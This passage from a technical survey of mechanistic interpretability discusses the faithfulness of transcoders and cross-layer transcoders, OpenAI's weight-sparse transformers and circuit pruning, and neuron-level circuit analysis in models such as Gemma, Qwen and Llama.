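| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

Among inputs without negative numbers, the transcoder is right on the repeated input and on those with a single non-zero number. The non-negative inputs it gets wrong are combinations that rarely occur in sparse data, so they add little to the average error. With these simple weights, negative numbers would cause more mistakes.

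Olah found that datapoint features need both repetition and sparsity pressure. Without a sparsity penalty, the new feature can't improve the transcoder, because the network's own neurons already give a perfect reconstruction. With a penalty, it helps by handling $p$ with one active feature instead of three. If a share $r$ of the training inputs are copies of $p$, and each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the new feature lowers the average penalty by $2r\lambda$. If $p$ is very rare, this reduction is too small to outweigh the errors on other inputs. The formula fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether datapoint features formed. In his main example, copies of $p$ made up only 5% of the data.

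### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The transcoder gives the right output at $p$, but it responds wrongly to small changes there. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the Jacobians of the network and of the invented transcoder are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

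Lowering one input to 0.9 lowered all of the transcoder's outputs because each one depends on all three inputs, whereas each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input.

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two tables, $\|J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here it equals 6. For an MLP that reads and writes the 2,304 numbers of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, each table would have more than five million entries. But there is a much cheaper way to estimate the penalty. If $v$ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

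$$\|J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{network}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2 ,$$

so training only has to compare how the two respond to random small changes.

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

This works in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons because the Jacobian at any input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Comparing Jacobians on many inputs therefore compares what the neurons do and ignores arbitrary differences in numbering and scaling.

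Olah points out some of the method's limits. A transcoder can largely avoid an ordinary sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are only weakly active. Olah reduced this problem with a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain small traces of those other things, and a good explanation should leave them out.

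A more basic limit is that the Jacobian depends only on a network's outputs. Two programs that give the same output for every input have the same Jacobians, even if one multiplies two numbers directly and the other uses squares. Jacobian matching is therefore still a test of fidelity, though a stricter one because it checks the neighbourhood of each example as well as the example itself. In a single ReLU layer, matching Jacobians reveals a lot about the neurons, but across several layers, different steps can produce the same Jacobian.

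Olah calls the whole experiment preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. Researchers have since used Jacobians to measure how faithful transcoders are in much larger models, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for Gemma 3.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested transcoders on a model between Olah's network and a normal language model. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. Its design was almost the same as the MLP's, so it could have copied the neurons. The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but when they matched each neuron's output weights to the closest feature, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did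 worse, at 0.465. The average weights rare and common neurons equally, so some of the mismatch may involve neurons that hardly affect the output. Even so, very low error in a language model does not guarantee that a transcoder has found the model's own units.

### Two steps turned into one

The second experiment, from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, concerns CLTs, whose features can write to their own layer and all later ones. The researchers built a network by hand to compute ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is 1 or −1, so there are 16 possible cases, and the expression is true in four of them.

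The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are 0. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the expression is true. If we change $d$ to −1, $h$ becomes 0 and $i = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$.

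The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 cases. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activate on one of the true cases and directly write the right values for both layers. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that should be zero.

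This is a lookup table, and a single step can compute it. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ is 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and 0 in the other 15 cases. Adding up four such features, one for each true case, gives the final answer directly from the inputs.

But the network needs its second step. If we stop the first layer's results from reaching the second layer, the second-layer neuron in the worked example computes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ instead of 1, and the network fails in all four true cases. The same cut changes nothing in the CLT, because its first-layer features write the final answer without going through the second layer. A person who read the CLT would conclude that the network has one step and wrongly predict that it would still work after the cut.

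The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. These also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

### Why training can reward the shortcut

A CLT's training loss rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but it doesn't reward preserving the steps in between. Once a first-layer feature is active, making it also write to later layers adds very little to the loss.

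The usual sparsity penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of its decoder directions. If a feature writes to four layers with a direction of length 1 in each, the combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one such direction each would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty can widen this difference, because it levels off for strongly active features. A TopK CLT fixes the number of active features, so the extra directions don't increase the penalty.

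Lookup tables grow quickly as problems get larger. With ten XORs instead of two, the table would need a feature for each of 1,024 true cases, while a two-layer network would need only 21 neurons. But the penalty counts active features, so a large table incurs little penalty if few of its entries are active at once. The number of available features still limits the shortcut, and the researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be impossible for many of the computations in real models.

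The XOR experiment shows that a CLT can learn a shortcut, but it doesn't isolate the sparsity penalty as the cause. In a true case, the CLT uses one active feature where the network uses three neurons. In a false case, it uses two or three features where the network uses one neuron or none. Over all 16 cases, the CLT averages about two active features and the network only 1.25 active neurons, so the lookup table isn't the sparsest possible description. Part of the reason may be that the researchers rescaled the outputs to have an average of zero, which turned outputs of zero into negative numbers.

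The researchers suggest measuring the length of each of a feature's decoder directions separately and adding the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to four layers would be 4. A similar penalty barely changed the spread of active features across layers in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, for example the next five. This would make long shortcuts harder and training would take much less compute, but a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers.

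### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs tend to replace later steps with early features, they should have unusually many active features in early layers. The researchers found this in GPT-2 small, where their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers in every layer.

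They found a similar pattern in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. On several dozen prompts, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a similar amount.

Other models show a more complicated pattern. In a CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, an average of 10 features were active per layer, with 13.8 in the third layer and only 0.9 in the last. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high counts in early layers to the extra directions, which are easy to add there. But the count peaked at 14.4 in the 16th of 36 layers, where the outputs were hardest to reconstruct. The joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes CLTs in which the count generally rose from layer to layer, then dropped sharply near the end.

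An uneven distribution would not prove that a CLT skips steps. CLTs exist partly because models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and one early feature can accurately represent all of that. Researchers have to interrupt the information between layers to tell this apart from a shortcut. The behaviour should mostly survive if the later layer only strengthens the information, but fail if the layer transforms it into something new, as in the XOR network.

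The most detailed example concerns the MIT License, a software licence that appears in a great many code repositories. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains two important groups of features. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. In this account, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with some memory of the licence.

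The verb-list features also work outside the licence. The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

The CLT's graph had no counterpart to these features. Its "sell" feature received input mainly from features in the first two layers, most of which identified particular tokens or were active all the time. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the text.

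The two graphs can't both be complete, but nobody knows the true mechanism. The suppression experiment shows that the verb-list features can affect the form of the verb, which is good evidence that the CLT missed something real. It doesn't show that the missing feature was absorbed into a shortcut. The two dictionaries came from different training projects, so the CLT could lack the feature for another reason, such as its size. The model might also really have memorized the licence, in which case the per-layer graph would exaggerate the role of grammar. The researchers call their evidence from language models preliminary.

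The joint report found that CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. This is consistent with the shortcut theory, because skipping a real step also shortens the path and can raise the score.

### Whether wrong steps matter if the outputs are right

When the researchers published the work online, one reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1.

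This is easy to do by hand for the simple four-feature table. With $a = b = 1$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the network computes $g = \text{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2$ and then $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. In the table, two features receive 3, which their threshold of 3 reduces to 0, and the other two receive −3, so all four output 0. The table and the network therefore disagree on this input, although they agree on all 16 original cases. The trained CLT has different weights and might respond differently, but we can't infer its response to other inputs from its perfect agreement on those 16 cases.

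The researchers welcomed this kind of test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. They pointed out that one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both give the right answer for every pair of whole numbers, including new ones, though their steps differ. The reader was willing to ignore these differences. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that interventions on the original model help tell such mechanisms apart, but not conclusively, because the changed features still come from the replacement.

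For many practical uses, a surrogate only needs to predict the model's outputs accurately. Someone who wants to know which loan applications a model will refuse can ignore how the surrogate works if it predicts future refusals correctly. But nobody can test every future input. Friedman and colleagues showed that simplified transformers could match the originals on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have large errors on other data. Knowing the model's real steps would give people a reason to trust predictions about inputs they have not tried.

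An engineer may also have questions about the steps themselves, such as whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, or what will happen if someone removes one of its parts. The answers can differ between two programs with identical outputs, as the cut between the XOR network's layers shows.

### Unfaithful or just too complicated

Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from another complaint about transcoders, that they describe the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and a sparse dictionary approximates the circle with 24 features, one for each hour. This description is roughly accurate, but it uses 24 features where one angle would be enough. Olah calls this a tax on understanding. He worries more about unfaithfulness, because people can still learn true things from a complicated but faithful description.

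Many cases, such as the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, are hard to classify, and Olah expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, calls the lookup-table description of addition "accurate in some sense" but very inefficient, and says it misses important structure in the model. The paper proposes replacing an MLP with a small number of active linear transformations, each of which can handle a whole family of related inputs that a transcoder would split into separate features.

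Haiku's lookup-table features are faithful if it detects 6 + 9 as a separate case, but they are more like the table in the XOR experiment if it adds by rotating points on a helix. The intervention on the journal citation doesn't settle this, because a model that added by rotation would probably also give a year ending in 8 if its activations were changed to represent 9 + 9.

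## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers: training a model to be readable

A surrogate or replacement model may not work like the model it is used to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model whose own parts are readable, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability by design. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing almost all of the weights to be zero in small transformers that write Python code.

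In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can take input from every number in the residual stream. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, and a person can follow the connections one at a time.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Each training step has two parts:

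1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero.

A deleted connection can therefore return if its update is large enough to displace a surviving one. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, the target is about one weight in a thousand.

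Gao and colleagues also used mild activation sparsity. They kept only the largest quarter of the activations non-zero, both inside each layer and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. This made circuits smaller for a given level of performance, but much stronger activation sparsity made them larger. The model also includes a dense table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

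### Pruning to a single task

To find out how a model does something, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels (single numbers in a head's queries, keys or values), and the residual channels that a layer reads or writes. Its edges are the non-zero weights between them. Pruning learns one on-off switch per node, shared across all prompts and positions, by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation over the training data (mean ablation).

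The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%, for the right answer. Across a range of targets, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The model's vocabulary combines brackets and quotation marks, so after `("` the right ending is `")`, and after `('` it is `')`. The circuit works as follows:

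1. **Two embedding channels.** One residual channel marks the token `("` and another marks `('`, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).
2. **Two neurons in the first MLP.** Neuron 985 is positive on both tokens, so it detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Neuron 460 is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it tells them apart. Each writes its result to its own residual channel.
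3. **One attention head in layer 10.** Head 82 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to wherever the detector was active and copies the type from there.
4. **One output channel.** The head writes the copied value to residual channel 83. A positive value promotes `")` and a negative one promotes `')`.

As an invented example, suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8+20)$, or 99.3%. If the type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.993 or −0.993.

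The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. If both neurons read both embedding channels, the nine edges are four into the neurons, two out of them, one into the key, one into the value and one out of the head. The constant query needs no edge.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers can find such a circuit without first choosing a task. Channel 83 also behaves as expected across the training data, with positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clear example, and other nodes are less clear.

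### Necessary, sufficient and predictive

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when every other node is held at its average activation. It is necessary if the model fails when the circuit's own nodes are held at their averages and the rest of the model runs normally. The circuits passed both tests, but the sufficiency result is partly guaranteed because pruning searches for circuits that pass that test.

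Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter one, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random piece of text, and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass it.

Their best evidence comes from a different circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a head in layer 4 checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. If the circuit works this way, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones.

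The full model did make this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched open brackets. These predictions could easily have failed, and they were about the full model rather than the pruned version. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

This second circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the short description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

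### What readability costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this difference is due to hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Sparse models use the faster units inefficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered irregularly among zeros.

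In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. They do not expect to train a leading model this way, and aim instead for a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

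An informal note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives a reason to accept these drawbacks. Other methods can also encourage few connections between features, but zero weights guarantee that no weak, accidental interactions are left to explain.

Sparse activations can make a small model fairly readable without sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparsely active transformer on children's stories. Its neurons scored 0.87 on the usual description test, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the model's probability for "eat". The researchers also found circuits of 50 neurons or fewer for 14 of 15 other prompts. But each circuit explains only one prompt, while the string circuit covers a whole task, and the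 neurons still have dense connections.

### Circuits the model doesn't use

Pruning rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, whether or not the full model reaches the answer in the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was mixed on a third. But Drori also found four signs that the circuits could be misleading:

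- **A nonsense task.** Drori pruned a model to continue sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with a typical probability above 95%. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the only value channels left are nearly silent on everything except names.
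- **Changed roles.** One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one.
- **Wrong generalization.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences.

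The missing attention is especially worrying because such a circuit could pass both of the original tests. It gives the right answers on its own, and removing its value channels would probably damage the full model.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with them even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. A commenter, apparently from the original team, replied that they had generally found averages gave smaller circuits. Drori's results therefore may not apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, and they do not undermine the successful predictions about brackets. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself.

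Normalization may be part of the problem. It amplifies the few nodes that remain after pruning, so a weak signal can decide the answer. Fixing the normalization scale at the full model's values made circuits much larger, and it improved generalization in one model but worsened it in another.

Another commenter suggested a more general explanation. Suppose two nodes add 5 and −5 to the score for a word, so together they have no effect. Deleting only the second raises the score by 5. With many such pairs, pruning can produce almost any answer by deleting the right nodes. The commenter proposed a harder test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to delete. A circuit that works only with a particular set of deletions would do badly.

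### Bridges to an existing model

Weight-sparse training produces a new model, so it doesn't explain the models people already use. To address this, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each bridge comes before an attention layer or an MLP, and every such layer has one. The bridge's encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder $g_i$ converts them back.

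Besides predicting text and translating activations accurately, the sparse model and the bridges learn to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\text{KL}\big(y,\; S_i(f_i(h_i))\big) + \text{KL}\big(y,\; D_i(g_i(s_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the dense model's output, and $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the dense and sparse activations before step $i$. The functions $S_i$ and $D_i$ run the remaining steps of the sparse and dense models. The first term starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, and the second does the reverse. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 256 ways to mix dense and sparse steps, but training uses only those that switch between models once.

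In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they edited a channel that showed whether a line of code should end in a colon. This shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, but the effect was weaker.

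The bridges make the sparse model a surrogate again, because people read it to learn about the dense model. As with transcoders, having to match the dense model at every step limits how far the sparse model's mechanism can differ. But the two experiments show only that the dense model uses information about quotation marks and colons in roughly the expected directions, not that it detects and copies a quotation mark through a circuit like the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

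### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of single MLP weights that hold across all of a model's training data. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters.

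To test a function, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the function said it mattered. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function said it did not matter, and called the share restored the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

If deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the function applies removes 0.00036 of that increase, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else removes the other 0.00004, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. One weight in OpenAI's model got an almost perfect score with a function that checks for the Python keywords `import` and `from`.

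| Model | Interpretable on new text | Reliably so across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the first column as 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The second column is more trustworthy, because a weight can look interpretable by luck in a single sample. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, since both were trained on the same stories. OpenAI's model was trained on Python, whose keywords may be easier to describe.

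Even in the best case, most non-zero weights have no reliable description. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions mostly check for particular tokens, so they can't describe a weight that responds to something like "this phrase refers to a person". They also predict only when a weight matters and don't explain what it computes.

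They can still reveal details that aren't visible in a neuron's activations. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems simply to detect numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and the functions suggest that different weights handle one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Factorizing the weights of a finished model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an input $h$, this gives

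$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot a_i)\, b_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is column $i$ of $A$ and $b_i$ is row $i$ of $B$. Each term is a new unit that reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. Researchers can then find circuits by keeping some units and holding the rest at their averages.

The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to match the matrix's outputs on a small sample of real activations. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The replacement was as accurate as a transcoder and needed less than 1% of the data. Its circuits also had far fewer edges, partly because transcoder features have dense connections.

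A matrix can be written as a product in infinitely many ways, so the units depend on the method as well as the model. Yan and colleagues compared the sparse approximation of a GPT-2 matrix with two factorizations that reproduced the matrix exactly but had dense factors. Circuits built from the dense factors needed more edges. The sparse units are therefore easier to trace, though this doesn't make them the units that the model "really" uses.

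Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulated. The loss on ordinary text was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues trained the non-zero values further. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch, with the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45. Its training used 2.9 billion tokens, while the factorized model's used 21 million on top of GPT-2's original training.

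This comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's sparsest models, because only about 68% of the weights were zero instead of 99.9%, and the model trained from scratch had no activation sparsity. The extra training also trained the factorized model to predict text well, not to match GPT-2, so a low loss doesn't show that its circuits still describe GPT-2.

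## Neurons and experts: the model's own sparsely active parts

Weight-sparse training and factorized weights replace a model's parts with new ones that are easier to read. In 2026, several groups argued that this is often unnecessary, because the neurons of current language models are already sparse and readable enough to study directly. Neurons are the units the model computes with, so, unlike the features in a learned dictionary, they are certain to be part of the model. An explanation built from neurons can still be wrong if it leaves out important ones or describes them badly.

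### What a gated neuron responds to

Most current open models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights instead of one. For a residual stream $x$, the neuron computes

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\, u .$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the ReLU, so $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. Since $u$ can be negative, $a$ can be too, and the neuron then subtracts its output list from the stream instead of adding it. Researchers therefore often count each neuron as two units, or poles, one for each sign.

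A strong activation is easier to interpret than a weak one because fewer kinds of input can produce it. Suppose that $g^2 + u^2$ never exceeds 50. An activation $gu$ of about 25 then requires both $g$ and $u$ to be close to 5. An activation of about 0.5 could come from $g = 5$ and $u = 0.1$, or from $g = 0.2$ and $u = 2.5$, and those two inputs may have little in common.

Shabalin and Piotrowski make this more precise. When the gate is open, $a$ is approximately $gu$, which changes fastest in the direction $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. If $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitudes, this direction is roughly $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive activations and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative ones. Each pole therefore has one input direction and one output direction, like a transcoder feature.

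One test of readability gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one more passage to match to one of the two units. When all the passages came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the example passages came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

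### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that earlier studies tested neurons unfairly. Those studies often compared SAE features against a baseline of the MLP's output, where each number is a mixture of thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

The remaining gap came from how the neurons were chosen. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which fixes the attention weights, normalization and gates at their values on the current input, much like the local replacement model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. RelP then multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It needs one backward pass through the model, while their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten.

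Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. The share of the behaviour that a circuit $C$ preserves is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit held at its average. With invented numbers, if the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the difference with everything averaged is 0, the circuit preserves 90%. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest of the model alone. A good circuit should then leave a share close to zero.

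About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. This was comparable to SAE circuits, which could also include the SAE's unexplained error as a component. But a list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour, far too many for a person to read.

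They also repeated an experiment Anthropic had done with a cross-layer transcoder. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model should identify the state as Texas and then answer "Austin". In an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, they used RelP to find 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. The sixth group, for the general idea of a state, had no such effect.

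The hand-picking makes this circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues left out more than 200 important neurons, and some of the 23 they kept fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The evidence from a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing. Adjusting it was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

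### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are good units, a transcoder might learn to copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. In Gemma 3, two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but most of its activity:

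| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

These figures use the looser threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of activations averaged over the second half of the layers was between 43% and 55% for the same four transcoders, and between 14% and 59% across all 13. So "over half" fairly describes many late layers, but not every transcoder.

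Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from neurons by keeping only the strongest few dozen activations in each layer. On Gemma 3 4B, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. They then trained a linear correction for each layer, $\hat y = Wy + b$, where $y$ is the output of the neurons they kept. The corrected model matched the original's next-token predictions more closely than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but its FVU remained much higher, meaning it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

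They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but their comparison favours neurons because they trained the correction, but not the transcoders, partly to reduce KL divergence. In the joint report's GPT-2 experiment, similar training lowered the KL divergence of transcoders too. The correction is also itself a learned component, with about 6.5 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B.

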